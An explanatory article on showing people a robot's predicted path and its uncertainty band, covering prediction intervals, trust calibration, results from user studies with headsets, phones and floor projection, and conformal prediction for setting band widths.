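# Showing people a robot's predicted path and its uncertainty: how to do it, and whether it improves trust and oversight

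## What a robot's uncertainty band is and what showing it is meant to achieve

Mobile robots and robot arms plan their movements a few seconds ahead, and their software can also estimate how far the real movement may stray from the plan. An uncertainty band shows that estimate as a strip around the predicted path, narrow close to the robot and usually wider further along. The robot can project the band onto the floor, a screen can display it, or an augmented reality (AR) headset can overlay it on the wearer's view of their surroundings. Showing the band is meant to help people near the robot, or in charge of it, anticipate its movements better and trust it neither too much nor too little.

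Take a crossing in a warehouse. A transport robot drives up the main aisle at 1.5 metres per second, and a worker with a hand cart approaches the same junction from a side aisle. The robot's planned path, the route its software is currently set to carry out, runs straight across. A projector draws the next three seconds of that path on the floor. Three seconds is the horizon of the prediction, the distance in time that it reaches ahead, and at this speed it comes to 4.5 metres. For the moment two seconds from now, the display marks a range from 2.6 to 3.4 metres ahead of the robot's present position, and the software gives a 95 per cent probability that the robot will then be inside it. Such a range, meant to contain a future value with a stated probability, is a prediction interval. The intervals for successive moments, drawn along the path, make up the uncertainty band. Coverage is the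 share of cases in which what happened fell inside: if 95 of every 100 such ranges turn out to contain the robot, coverage is 95 per cent. (The figures for this crossing, here and below, are invented.)

A floor has two dimensions, so in practice each interval is a small region, often a circle or an ellipse. At the crossing, the region's length along the path matters more than its width, because the worker mainly needs to know when the robot will be in the junction. A strip that widens only sideways does not show this timing.

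The worker here is a bystander, someone who is only near the robot. A colleague loading it would be a co-worker, and a supervisor who could stop or steer it from a control room would be an operator.

### The next run and the average run

Prediction intervals are easily confused with confidence intervals. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, uses "confidence interval" for estimates of a fixed but unknown quantity, such as an average, and "prediction interval" for a future value, which is still random at the time of the forecast. Suppose the robot's log holds 400 earlier runs through this junction, and two seconds after a fixed starting mark the robot had travelled 3.00 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that average is plus or minus 2 centimetres, because 400 runs are enough to estimate it precisely. The 95 per cent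 prediction interval for the next run is plus or minus 39 centimetres.

The difference comes from a single term in the standard regression formula. Amirshirzad, Eren and Oztop (2024), in *Context-Based Echo State Networks with Prediction Confidence for Human-Robot Shared Control*, use a version of it to put prediction intervals around movements that a learned model generates for a robot arm:

$$\hat{Y} \pm t_{\alpha/2}\; s\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(X-\bar{X})^2}{\sum_i (X_i-\bar{X})^2}}$$

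Here Ŷ is the predicted value, s is the scatter of past observations around the fitted line, n is the number of observations, and t is a multiplier that depends on the chosen probability (about 2 for 95 per cent). The last fraction grows as the new case X moves away from the average of the past ones. It drops out in the warehouse example because every run starts from the same mark. The 1 under the root represents the scatter of the single new run. Without it, the formula gives the confidence interval for the average. More data shrink the other terms but not the 1, so after 1,600 runs the confidence interval would be down to 1 centimetre while the prediction interval would still be 39 centimetres. A floor display that drew the confidence interval would be correct about the average but would mislead nearly everyone who read it.

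According to a statistics column from ASTM, the standards organisation, a prediction interval requires the future observation to come from the same process, under the same conditions, as the past sample. A wet floor or a heavier pallet breaks that condition. The display itself may also break it, because workers could not see the band and react to it during the 400 logged runs.

Chatfield reports that prediction intervals tend to be too narrow in practice, partly because forecasters are unsure of their model and partly because the environment changes. A band labelled 95 per cent may therefore contain the actual outcome less than 95 per cent of the time. One remedy is conformal prediction, which uses past prediction errors to set the band's width so that its coverage reaches a chosen level.

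The word "coverage" can also mislead. If a band has six intervals, one for each half-second up to three seconds, and each contains the robot 95 per cent of the time, the robot will still leave the band somewhere along the path more than 5 per cent of the time. The figure would be 26 per cent if the misses were independent, but a robot that is late at two seconds is probably still late at two and a half, so the true figure lies somewhere between 5 and 30 per cent. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), which describes a controller for a robot that balances on a ball, gives the usual solution, which is to divide the permitted 5 per cent among the steps and accept a larger region at each. A worker who takes the band to mean "the robot will stay inside this strip" is relying on this wider band.

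### Forecasts of the robot and forecasts of people

The band at the crossing surrounds the robot. Roboticists often compute bands around people instead, for the robot's planner to use rather than for a person to see. *CoCoNav* (2026), a method for steering a robot through crowds, is one example. A learned model uses each pedestrian's recent movement to predict their next positions. The method then uses the errors of earlier predictions to set a no-go margin for each future time step. The planner chooses a movement for the robot, checks that it stays clear of the margins, carries out only the first command and starts again.

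The forecasts of the robot's path and the pedestrian's path are uncertain for different reasons. The robot's software chooses the robot's route, so the uncertainty is in how closely the wheels will follow that route and whether the software will change it. The robot doesn't control where the pedestrian goes, but uncertainty about the pedestrian makes the robot's path less certain too, because the robot will brake or swerve if the pedestrian steps out.

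If the robot's sensors miss a worker, the planner does not predict that the robot will brake for them, so the floor display shows a narrow band around the robot's path. The narrow band means only that the software predicts the robot will follow the line, so the worker can't take it as a sign that the robot has detected them.

### Why the band widens

The band widens partly because the effect of a measurement error grows with time. If the robot's sensors misjudge its heading by one degree, it will be 2.6 centimetres to the side of its predicted position after one second and 8 centimetres after three. A 5 per cent error in measured speed will put it 7.5 centimetres off after one second and 22.5 centimetres off after three.

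A robot's models of the floor, the load and the motors are imperfect, so each step of a prediction adds new errors. Chatfield notes that these accumulate under nearly all forecasting methods. For one simple method, exponential smoothing, the variance of the error h steps ahead is [1 + (h − 1)α²]σ², where σ² is the variance one step ahead and α is the weight on the latest observation. When α is 1, the forecast repeats the last observation, and the typical error after four steps is twice that after one. Better training can remove only some of this error. Amirshirzad and colleagues distinguish noise in the data, which training cannot reduce, from error that arises because a model has seen too few examples or is too simple, which training can in principle reduce.

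Predictions of vehicles on highways show the same pattern. In a scenario plotted in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026), the uncertainty regions start small and grow as the prediction extends further ahead. The predicted path stays close to the true one for about the first five seconds.

Replanning creates a different kind of uncertainty, because it can change the robot's path abruptly. *Evaluating the Impact of Adaptive Extended Reality on Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes a mobile robot that calculates its overall route once, around known fixed obstacles, and recalculates its local route continuously. If the worker steps into the junction, the local route may end in a stop, so three seconds from now the robot will be either 4.5 metres further on or standing still short of the crossing, and hardly ever in between. A symmetrical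 "plus or minus" interval describes these outcomes badly, so Chatfield's advice to check that errors are roughly normal before using one is especially relevant here.

Uncertainty bands also don't always widen as they extend further into the future. Chatfield describes seasonal forecasts whose intervals are widest around the seasonal peak and narrower after it. Similarly, the band for a robot heading to a fixed loading dock could be wide while the robot passes through a busy junction and narrow once it has docked, when its position is nearly certain.

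### From seeing the band to acting on it

Showing the band is meant to help people anticipate what the robot will do. This should lead them to trust it to the right degree, and then to move, wait or intervene at a better moment.

Human-factors researchers call the early part of this chain situation awareness. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses Endsley's definition, which has three levels: perceiving the elements of one's surroundings, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. At the crossing, the worker notices the robot and the line on the floor, understands that the line is the robot's route, and expects the robot in the junction in about two seconds. The band helps with projection, but it is of little use to someone who has not noticed it or mistakes it for a floor marking.

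Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report of the US Army Research Laboratory, turned these levels into a list of what a display should offer: the machine's current state, goals and proposed actions, then the reasoning behind them, then the projected outcome and its uncertainty. Under time pressure, they say, the proposed action and the projected outcome may be enough, which fits a worker who has two seconds to look and doesn't need the robot's reasons for its route. They expect the right information to lead to calibrated trust, then a sound choice between using the automation and overriding it, then better performance. Their model applies to the crossing by analogy, because they wrote for operators of military systems, who can reject a machine's plan, while a bystander can mostly only wait, walk on or step aside.

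Trust and reliance are separate. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, in this case acting on what the robot shows or does. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. A worker may trust the display and still wait because the cart is heavy, or distrust it and step out because the shift is behind on its orders.

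Trust is calibrated when it is high where the robot is reliable and low where it is not. Over-reliance means relying on a machine for more than it can do. Lee and See cite the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not intervene after a navigation fault. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Under-reliance means rejecting a machine that would have worked well, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) point out that the two mistakes have unequal consequences with robots, because overestimating a robot can end in a collision, while underestimating it wastes a useful machine.

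Chen and colleagues sort an operator's choices by whether the automation was right. Applied to a display which shows that the robot will stop before the junction, their scheme looks like this:

| What the robot does | What the worker does | Chen and colleagues' term |
|---|---|---|
| Stops as shown | Crosses | Proper use |
| Stops as shown | Waits anyway | Disuse |
| Drives on | Holds back | Proper disuse |
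| Drives on | Steps out | Misuse |
| Drives on | Reacts, but dodges into its path | Error |

A good display should make the first and third rows more common, but it need not make people more trusting. Chen and colleagues write that "it is not expected that trust will increase with transparency", because a person who learns that a system is unreliable should trust it less. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "justified trust" for the same goal. Justified trust is also the main argument for showing a band rather than a bare line. A band can be narrow on a quiet morning and wide in a crowded junction, which gives the worker a reason to treat them differently, while a line looks the same in both.

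The chain also assumes that the person can act on the information. Grubert, Dudley and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control* that people working with robots need ways to correct, approve or interrupt a plan as well as see it, since a plan can become unsuitable while the robot is carrying it out. Safety functions are the parts of a machine, such as an automatic stop, that people rely on to prevent injury. The band cannot replace them, because the robot at the crossing has to stop even for a worker who never looks down.

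### Understanding, feeling sure and deciding well

Showing the band can have three effects, any of which can occur without the others. People may better understand where the robot is going and how far it may deviate. Their self-reported confidence, meaning how sure they say they are of their own judgement, may rise. This is distinct from the confidence level displayed for the robot's prediction, such as a "95 per cent" printed beside the band. People may also make better decisions, such as crossing only when there is time.

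Suppose that before the warehouse installs the projector, the worker judges 100 times whether there is time to cross. The worker is right 80 times and reports being 65 per cent sure on average. The 20 mistakes happen when somebody hidden behind the racks makes the robot brake or swerve. The warehouse then installs the projector, which shows a crisp line and a narrow band that its engineers computed from runs through an empty junction. The worker now knows the robot's planned path and reports being 90 per cent sure. But the display contains no information about hidden people, so the same 20 judgements go wrong. The worker understands the robot somewhat better and is 25 points more confident, but makes no better decisions than before. The worker's confidence, which used to be too low, is now too high, and the worker may stop glancing down the aisle and get some of the other 80 judgements wrong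 as well.

The National Academies report describes a similar risk with automated systems' explanations of their actions. Such explanations can raise trust, and with it the risk of over-reliance, even when they contain no meaningful new information.

If the engineers recompute the band from runs through a busy junction, it becomes much wider at peak times. The worker then feels only 60 per cent sure, waits when in doubt, and gets 90 of 100 right. This display would score lower than the narrow one on a questionnaire about confidence. Pagliarani and colleagues therefore prefer behavioural evidence, such as how often people rely on a robot, monitor it or intervene, to attitude ratings. Measuring whether people understand the band is not enough either, because a worker who reads it perfectly gains nothing if the projection appears half a second before the robot does, or if the racks leave no room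 to step aside.

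## Choosing whom the display serves and what it shows

Before choosing colours or hardware, a designer has to settle who will look at the display, what decision that person faces and how many seconds they have to make it. The answers determine what to draw. A display can show the robot's goal (the place or object it is heading for) or its planned path. It can mark all the space the robot may occupy during the next few seconds, without showing when it will be in each part. It can also show the robot's forecast of the path the person will take as they walk or reach. Each of these is worth drawing only if seeing it could change what the person does.

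### A co-worker, a bystander and an operator

A co-worker assembling gearboxes at a bench beside a robot arm needs to see the space that the whole arm will pass through. (This case and the operator's below are invented.) Parts lie in two bins, and the worker has to decide whether to reach into the near bin now or wait for the arm to finish. Showing only the arm's goal could mislead the worker, because the elbow may sweep over the near bin even when the arm is heading for the far one. Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays*, considered drawing only the gripper's path, but decided against it for their trial because the other joints can hit things too.

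Once the arm is moving, the worker has perhaps half a second, which is too little time to study a drawing, so the robot has to wait before it moves. In Rosen and colleagues' system, the arm stays still while someone wearing a headset inspects the plan, and it moves only when the wearer says "move". A wearer who dislikes the plan can request another, which will almost certainly differ because the planning software is partly random. Waiting for approval before every movement would hardly be practical on a production line, but a one-second pause might be.

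A robot's forecast of where a co-worker will reach matters to that co-worker only if the arm adapts to it. If the software predicts that the worker will reach into the near bin and routes the arm around their hand there, a worker who is about to reach into the far bin needs to know both the prediction and the arm's route.

The worker with the hand cart, who reaches the warehouse junction about two seconds before the robot, is a bystander with a different problem. Showing the robot's goal hardly helps, unless the robot will stop before the junction. Showing the planned path helps if it includes timing. Marking the floor that the robot may occupy in the next three seconds is cruder, but it suits someone with a heavy cart and two seconds to decide, because the worker only has to judge whether the next step falls inside the marked area.

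People do not necessarily stay out of floor areas marked for a robot, though. In *Human Non-Compliance with Robot Spatial Ownership Communicated via Augmented Reality*, Chang, Luebbers and colleagues had people work near an autonomous drone in a noisy room. A headset showed them a coloured grid on the floor marking the drone's areas, and they could ask for space by pointing. As the title indicates, they did not always stay out of the drone's areas. Marking a larger area than the robot usually needs, for safety, may make this worse, because people who rarely see the robot use most of it have a reason to cut across.

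A second line on the floor, running from the worker's feet along the route the software predicts for them, would show the worker that the robot has detected them. A planned path or a narrow band doesn't show this. If the second line is missing, the worker has good reason to wait. If it ends at the edge of the junction, the software predicts that the worker will stop there, and the robot will probably keep going. There is little research on how people read such forecasts. *XR-DT* (2025), which describes an AR system for helping people and mobile robots understand each other, reports substantial progress in predicting human behaviour but limited attention to how people perceive and trust what robots infer.

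An operator watching eight hospital delivery robots from a control room has to decide which robot to look at, then whether to stop it or send it another way, and may have half a minute to do so. Showing each robot's path for the next three seconds would be nearly useless, because each path would be out of date before the operator had looked at the other seven. Goals and whole routes stay valid for longer, and they reveal errors the operator can correct, such as a robot bound for the wrong ward or two robots about to meet head-on in a narrow corridor. Forecasts of individual pedestrians would mostly add clutter, except to explain why a robot has stopped. Binghamton University's *Research improves robot/human relations using augmented reality* presents choosing the most important information as the key question in research led by Shiqi Zhang on augmented-reality systems for monitoring warehouse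 robots.

Extra graphics can make an operator's work harder. In *Evaluating the Impact of Adaptive Extended Reality on Human-Robot Interaction*, people steered a mobile robot with a gripper through several rooms to pick up and place objects, using each of four display settings for ten minutes. They reported less mental demand, effort and frustration when the headset laid graphics over the real rooms than when it replaced most or all of the view with virtual content. They did best when they could adjust the mixture themselves. Somebody watching eight robots has even less attention to spare than these operators, who were controlling one.

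### What people gain from the plan alone

An uncertainty band has to improve on a plain display of the plan, so its designer needs to know how well the plain display works. Rosen and colleagues measured this with a task close to the co-worker's decision, in which 32 people judged whether a robot arm would hit blocks on a table. Half of the arm's 14 prerecorded movements led to a collision, and the blocks hid one another, so no single viewpoint showed them all.

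Each participant judged the 14 movements under three conditions. With no display, they watched the real arm move and pressed a stop button if they expected it to hit something. With a monitor, the real arm stayed still while they viewed a 3D model of it with a trail of its future positions, using a mouse and keyboard to change the viewpoint. With a headset, they saw the same trail laid over the real table and could walk around it.

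| | No display | Monitor | Headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 60% | 66% | 76% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.79 | 0.94 | 1.79 |
| Average time per judgement | not comparable | 19.4 s | 12.0 s |
| Reported workload (0–100) | 37 | 42 | 35 |
| Felt able to predict collisions (1–7) | 4.1 | 3.4 | 5.3 |

Sensitivity compares how often people predicted a collision when there was one with how often they predicted one when there was none. Pressing stop every time would not raise it. Guessing would give 50 per cent correct and a sensitivity of zero, so people with no display did not do much better than chance.

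People judged more accurately with the headset than with the monitor or no display. Rosen and colleagues report a 15 per cent improvement over the monitor, relative to the monitor's score. That is ten percentage points, or between one and two more correct judgements out of 14. People also did better with the monitor than with no display, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.065). Seeing the plan where the robot would move therefore helped, but it is unclear whether seeing it on a screen did. With the monitor, people felt slightly less able to predict collisions than with no display, though this difference could also be chance.

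The comparison with no display is the weaker part of the trial. Everyone did that condition first, so they had already judged the same 14 movements at least once before they put on the headset. Without a display, they also had to decide while the arm was moving. The comparison between headset and monitor is sounder because half the participants used the headset first and half used the monitor first.

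The trial also shows a limit to what an uncertainty band could add. The movements were recorded and fixed, so the plan had no uncertainty, yet people with the headset still misjudged about one movement in four. They may have misread the geometry, or the overlay may have been out of place, since the researchers noticed it drift by several centimetres over long use. A band could allow for the drift but would not correct a misreading. Taking 12 seconds per judgement is acceptable when approving a movement in advance, but the worker at the junction has only two.

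One reason to show a drone's path is that a robot with no face or arms may be unable to coordinate through gestures and gaze, as people do. Walker, Hedayati and colleagues (2018) explored AR graphics as a substitute in *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality*. A wheeled transport robot has the same limitation, and it can also be out of sight.

*Seeing Thru Walls* (2021) tested an AR display of a robot that is out of sight. Eighteen people did a warehouse-style picking task three times, making five retrievals each time, while a mobile robot that they might meet moved around the same space. They rated the risk of a collision at 4.1 out of 7 without AR and 2.3 when AR showed them the hidden robot and its intended path. Their rating of how efficiently they could do the task rose from 4.4 to 5.6. People evidently felt safer, but the ratings do not establish that they were. AR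 also showed the robot's current position together with its path, and when a robot is behind a wall, seeing its position could account for much of the relief.

In *Your Way Or My Way* (2023), Yu, Hoggenmüller and Tomitsch of the University of Sydney tested the effect of showing pedestrians the path a robot predicts they will take. They developed the design with two expert focus groups, then compared three conditions in virtual reality, in which the robot showed nothing, only its own intended route, or that route together with the pedestrian's predicted path. Showing the predicted path made the robot easier to understand and increased people's trust in it.

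The display also encouraged people to explore how the robot behaved, plausibly because a pedestrian who changes direction can watch the forecast change and learn what the robot has detected. This could be a good way to learn about a robot in virtual reality, but in a real aisle people would be stepping in front of a moving machine to see what happens. The rise in trust is also justified only if the forecasts are good, and a trial with poor forecasts would be needed to find out whether people notice the difference.

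In 2026, Sonia Chacko of Bowling Green State University and Vikram Kapila of New York University published a test of a phone app for people near mobile robots. Over the phone's view of the room, the app draws the robot's destination, its planned route, or a moving virtual copy of the robot with a buffer zone around it. According to NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes*, 58 people viewed such scenes and answered questions based on the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), a standard test of all three levels of situation awareness. They scored 86.5 per cent on average and did particularly well at recognising obstacles and finding places out of the robot's way. More than 96 per cent said the app helped them understand the robot's intentions better and made them more confident in predicting its behaviour.

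NYU Tandon says the participants became significantly better at anticipating the robot, but the size of the benefit is unknown because it gives no scores for people who answered the same questions without the app. The app adds a great deal if those people would have scored 50 per cent, but little if they would have scored 80. People may be able to recognise an obstacle without the app, for instance. The 96 per cent figure does not resolve this, because people cannot easily judge how well they would have understood the robot without the app. The participants also did not have to act on their answers by moving out of a robot's way.

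The app's buffer zone marks where a collision or interference could occur. It looks somewhat like an uncertainty band because it surrounds the robot and moves with it, but it has no stated probability of containing the robot.

### Headset, phone or flat screen

A display may do better than no display because of the information it shows or because of how it shows it. Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026), in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, separated the two by giving the same information to 15 people through AR glasses and to another 15 through a map on a phone. They also criticise earlier evaluations, including Chacko and Kapila's, for testing awareness of the robot far more than awareness of the surroundings, and for using stationary robots or static virtual scenes.

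The participants carried out a mock search-and-rescue mission in a cluttered room. A four-legged robot explored ahead and marked the tables where it had found a task, and the participants walked from one marked table to the next. Both devices showed the robot's position, its planned path for the next 4.5 metres and a route for the person to follow. The glasses overlaid all this on the person's view of the room and added a small map in a corner.

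The researchers interrupted the mission three times, blanked out the view and asked six questions, half about the robot and half about the surroundings. Before one interruption, a remote-control car shot out from behind a table. Before another, the participant's path led towards an obstacle at head height, and before the third, somebody walked in while looking at a phone.

The glasses helped people know where the robot was. At the first interruption, 13 of the 15 people with glasses located it correctly, compared with 7 of the 15 with a phone. The glasses did not help people understand what the robot was doing or anticipate where it would go next, which is the main purpose of drawing a planned path. People with glasses were also no better at noticing the car, the obstacle or the stranger.

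Eye tracking suggests why. People with a phone spent 65 per cent of their fixation time (the time their eyes rested on something) on its screen. People with glasses spent 35 per cent on the small map and another 28 per cent on the graphics drawn in the room. Both groups spent about 30 per cent on the real room. Qu and colleagues conclude that designers should use such graphics sparingly, and suggest replacing a continuous route with signs at key points. They expect that people who are used to the glasses will need to look at the graphics less, but have not tested this.

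People with glasses noticed no more unexpected changes than people with phones, but they rated their confidence in noticing them higher, at 3.0 out of 5 against 2.5. With 15 people in each group, this difference in confidence could be chance (p = 0.09), and the trial could also have missed a modest effect on awareness of the room. Both groups wore the headset, which the researchers needed for tracking, and it narrowed everyone's side vision. Because everyone had a display of some kind, the trial cannot show whether seeing the planned path helped people to anticipate the robot.

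The headset helped people more in Rosen and colleagues' trial than in Qu and colleagues', probably in large part because the tasks differed. Rosen's participants had only one thing to judge, while Qu's had to attend to a robot, a route and several surprises as they walked through an obstacle course. A headset therefore looks like a reasonable choice for a co-worker who inspects a robot arm's plan before the arm moves. Its advantage is less certain for people walking about, and bystanders often won't be wearing one.

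A phone is no better for the worker with the cart, who has no free hand to hold it. Projecting the path on the floor doesn't require the bystander to hold or wear anything, but a projector can only draw on surfaces, so it suits the path of a wheeled robot better than that of a robot arm's elbow, which moves through the air.

### When a band is worth adding

The robots in these trials had little need to change their plans. Rosen and colleagues used recorded movements, and in Qu and colleagues' trial a researcher steered the robot along the same route every time. In such conditions, a plain line shows nearly everything there is to know about the robot's path. A band becomes useful when the plan often changes and the person can respond.

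An example with invented figures, using the worker at the junction, illustrates this. Suppose that on 100 occasions the line on the floor shows enough time to cross. Waiting for the robot to pass takes 6 seconds. If the worker crosses and the robot changes its plan, the robot stops automatically and avoids a collision, but restarting it takes a minute. Waiting therefore saves time on average when the chance of a change is above 6 in 60, or one in ten.

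If the plan changes on 20 of the 100 occasions, a worker who sees only the line does best to wait every time, losing 600 seconds in total. A second worker also sees a band, which is wide on 30 occasions, including 18 of the 20 on which the plan changes. This worker waits on those 30, losing 180 seconds, and crosses on the other 70. The plan changes on two of those 70, and the worker loses another 120 seconds, for a total of 300.

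If the plan changes on only 2 of the 100 occasions, the worker with the plain line does best to cross every time and loses 120 seconds. Suppose another worker sees a band that is wide on ten occasions, including one of the two changes, and waits whenever it is wide. This worker also loses 120 seconds, 60 from the ten waits and 60 from the other change.

If the worker already knew how often the plan changed, a band of the same width on all 100 occasions would save nothing in either case. The width has to vary with the risk, and by enough to change what the person does. A band that widens when the chance of a change rises from 2 to 5 per cent may be accurate, but it doesn't help this worker, who should cross either way.

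The calculation also leaves out the attention people give to the band. Qu and colleagues' eye tracking indicates that graphics in the room can take up the attention they were supposed to free. At a junction where forklifts also pass, the distraction could outweigh a saving of three seconds per crossing.

An uncertainty band around the displayed path adds little for a co-worker at a bench if the robot arm waits for approval and then carries out exactly the plan it showed. The band becomes useful if the arm replans while moving, or if the worker's hand has to pass within a few centimetres of it, where tracking errors and overlay drift matter. An operator supervising eight robots has a stronger reason to want a band, because a wide one could identify the robot whose plan is most likely to change, but this helps only if the operator can slow or reroute that robot in time. A designer may also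 be able to remove the need for a band by making the robot keep to its displayed path for the next two seconds unless it has to stop.

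## Computing a band that is right as often as it claims

Prediction software usually estimates how uncertain each predicted position is, but a band drawn directly from these estimates can be far too narrow. Conformal prediction corrects the width using little more than a sorted list of past prediction errors. The corrected band is right as often as it claims only on average, and only while new runs resemble past ones. People who react to the robot can make new runs differ from past ones, and the band may then be wrong more often than it claims, even on average.

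### Where the raw spread comes from

Some models output a spread along with each predicted position. Busellato, Cunico and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, use such a model to keep a robot arm clear of a person's hand. The model uses the palm's recent positions to compute a mean and a variance for each coordinate at each future step. The arm's safety margin changes with the variance.

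Engineers can also train several models for the same job and measure how much their predictions differ. Or they can run one model many times with different random inputs to generate many possible futures, then draw a band that contains 90 per cent of them.

All of these methods can produce a band that is too narrow. A model that outputs a variance typically assumes that its errors follow a bell curve. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that errors usually don't, so the variance can be unreliable however much data the model has learned from. Several models trained on the same recordings may all be wrong in the same way, for instance if nobody recorded the robot on a wet floor. Their predictions then agree closely, which produces a narrow band in the wrong place. Sampled futures have a similar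 weakness, because a model is unlikely to generate events that its training data lacked.

Amirshirzad and colleagues show a case of this with learned arm movements. They gave a point that the movement had to pass through to a rival model that outputs a variance. The model generated a path that missed the point by a wide margin, with a narrow spread around the path.

In *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, Marques and Berenson (2026) simulated a robot crossing patches of normal and slippery floor, and predicted its movement with a model that describes only the normal floor. The model's 90 per cent regions contained the robot's next state 90 per cent of the time on the normal floor and 6.4 per cent of the time on the slippery floor.

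### From past errors to a half-width

To set the band's width at one future moment, say two seconds ahead, conformal prediction needs five steps:

1. Collect n past runs that played no part in training the prediction model.
2. For each run, measure the distance between the predicted position at two seconds and the robot's actual position.
3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest.
4. Choose the accepted miss rate, a, and take the error whose rank is (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up.
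5. Use that error as the half-width of the band at two seconds or, on a floor, as the radius of a circle.

With 99 runs and an accepted miss rate of 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the half-width is the 90th smallest error. At the warehouse junction this might be 33 centimetres. If the software predicts that the robot will be 3 metres ahead in two seconds, the display marks the range from 2.67 to 3.33 metres.

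Adding 1 to n counts the next run's error along with the past ones. If the next run is like the past ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking of all 100 runs, so it has a 90 in 100 chance of being among the 90 smallest. This doesn't depend on how the errors are distributed or how good the prediction model is. A poor model makes large errors, so its band is wide. Coverage won't be far above the target either. Angelopoulos and Bates put the upper limit at 1 − a + 1/(n + 1), which is 91 per cent here, as long as no two errors are exactly equal.

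A display that shows five future moments needs a stricter rule for the 90 per cent to apply to all five together. The simplest solution, as with *Safe-Ballbot*, is to divide the accepted miss rate of 0.10 equally among the moments, so each gets 0.02. The band at each moment then uses the 98th smallest of the 100 errors (100 × 0.98). At two seconds, that error might be 47 centimetres instead of 33.

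| Past runs | Rank for one moment at 90% | Rank at each of five moments, 90% for all together |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18th | none (needs a 20th) |
| 49 | 45th | 49th |
| 99 | 90th | 98th |
| 999 | 900th | 980th |

With 19 runs, the rule for a single moment takes the 18th smallest error. The rule for five moments gives 20 × 0.98 = 19.6, which rounds up to 20, but there is no 20th error. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) sets the half-width to infinity in such cases, meaning that no finite band can carry the stated guarantee. A band drawn from the largest of the 19 errors would lack that guarantee, even though it would look reasonable on the floor. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) gives the smallest usable number of runs as (1 − a)/a, where a is the miss rate. This is 9 runs for a miss rate of 0.1 and 49 for a miss rate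 of 0.02.

Another way to cover the whole path is to score each run by its largest error at any of the five moments, then apply the ordinary rule to those scores. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) uses this method. Nineteen runs are then enough, because the half-width is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores. But the band has the same width everywhere. Errors usually grow with time, so the three-second errors set the width, and the band is wider than it needs to be close to the robot.

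The sample size, n, must be the number of separate runs. A robot that makes ten forecasts a second produces 6,000 in ten minutes, but forecasts made moments apart describe almost the same movement, so an engineer who sets n to 6,000 will be much too sure of the result.

### Letting the width vary

The procedure above produces the same width for a quiet aisle and a crowded junction, which defeats the main purpose of showing a band rather than a line. The raw spread is useful here. Even if it is too narrow overall, it may be larger in difficult situations than in easy ones. Engineers can divide each past error by the raw spread that the software gave at the time, sort the resulting ratios and pick one by the same rank. The new half-width is that ratio multiplied by the current raw spread:

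$$\text{half-width} = \hat{q} \times u$$

Here u is the raw spread for the current forecast and q̂ is the chosen ratio. If the 90th smallest of 99 ratios is 1.8, a raw spread of 5 centimetres in an empty aisle gives a half-width of 9 centimetres, and a raw spread of 25 centimetres at a busy junction gives one of 45 centimetres.

This band still has 90 per cent coverage on average even if the raw spread is meaningless. But its width would also be meaningless, so a worker who has learned to wait when the band is wide would be waiting at random. Angelopoulos and Bates stress that the guarantee always holds, but that how useful the result is depends mostly on the score.

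They generally prefer to start instead from quantile regression, in which a model learns the lower and upper edges of the range directly. Conformal prediction then moves both edges outwards or inwards by the same distance. The range can be asymmetrical, which suits a robot that often arrives late and seldom early. It works less well for a robot that will either cross or stop short, because a single range has to include all the floor in between.

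### What the 90 per cent refers to

A worker who meets the robot 60 times in a shift should expect it to leave a 90 per cent band about six times. If the meetings are independent, the number would vary by chance between two and ten on most shifts. Dividing the miss rate among several moments makes the band cautious, so the robot would leave it somewhat less often. An exit may mean only that the robot was a few centimetres behind its predicted position, not that it hit anything. But a worker who has been told that the robot stays inside the band will see it leave on the first day.

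The six exits may not be spread evenly. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population in which nine people in ten belong to one group and the rest to another. A method that is always right for the first group and always wrong for the second has 90 per cent coverage. In the warehouse, 54 of the 60 meetings might take place in open aisles and six beside the loading bay, where forklifts make the robot swerve. The band could be right in all 54 and wrong in all six, so its label would be accurate even though the band was always wrong in the place where the worker most needs it. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Dynamics Uncertainty via Local Conformal Calibration* (2024) gives this as a reason why average coverage alone is of limited use in robotics, since situations that are rare in the past runs can have very poor coverage.

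As expected, a single conformal width in Marques and Berenson's simulation gave 100 per cent coverage on the normal floor but 62 to 72 per cent on the slippery floor, depending on the map. The regions for the normal floor were 40 to 53 times larger in volume than they needed to be. That volume includes speed as well as position, so the regions were roughly two and a half times too wide in each dimension.

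With a finite number of runs, no method can guarantee 90 per cent coverage in every individual situation unless it marks the whole floor. The practical compromise is to sort situations into groups and calibrate each group separately. Marques and Berenson used a decision tree to form the groups from the robot's speed, its commanded acceleration and a picture of the floor ahead. Coverage was between 90.5 and 93.8 per cent on both kinds of floor, with regions at most 15 per cent larger than the ideal. The calibration runs came from other maps with similar-looking floors, so the robot didn't have to cross every slippery patch beforehand.

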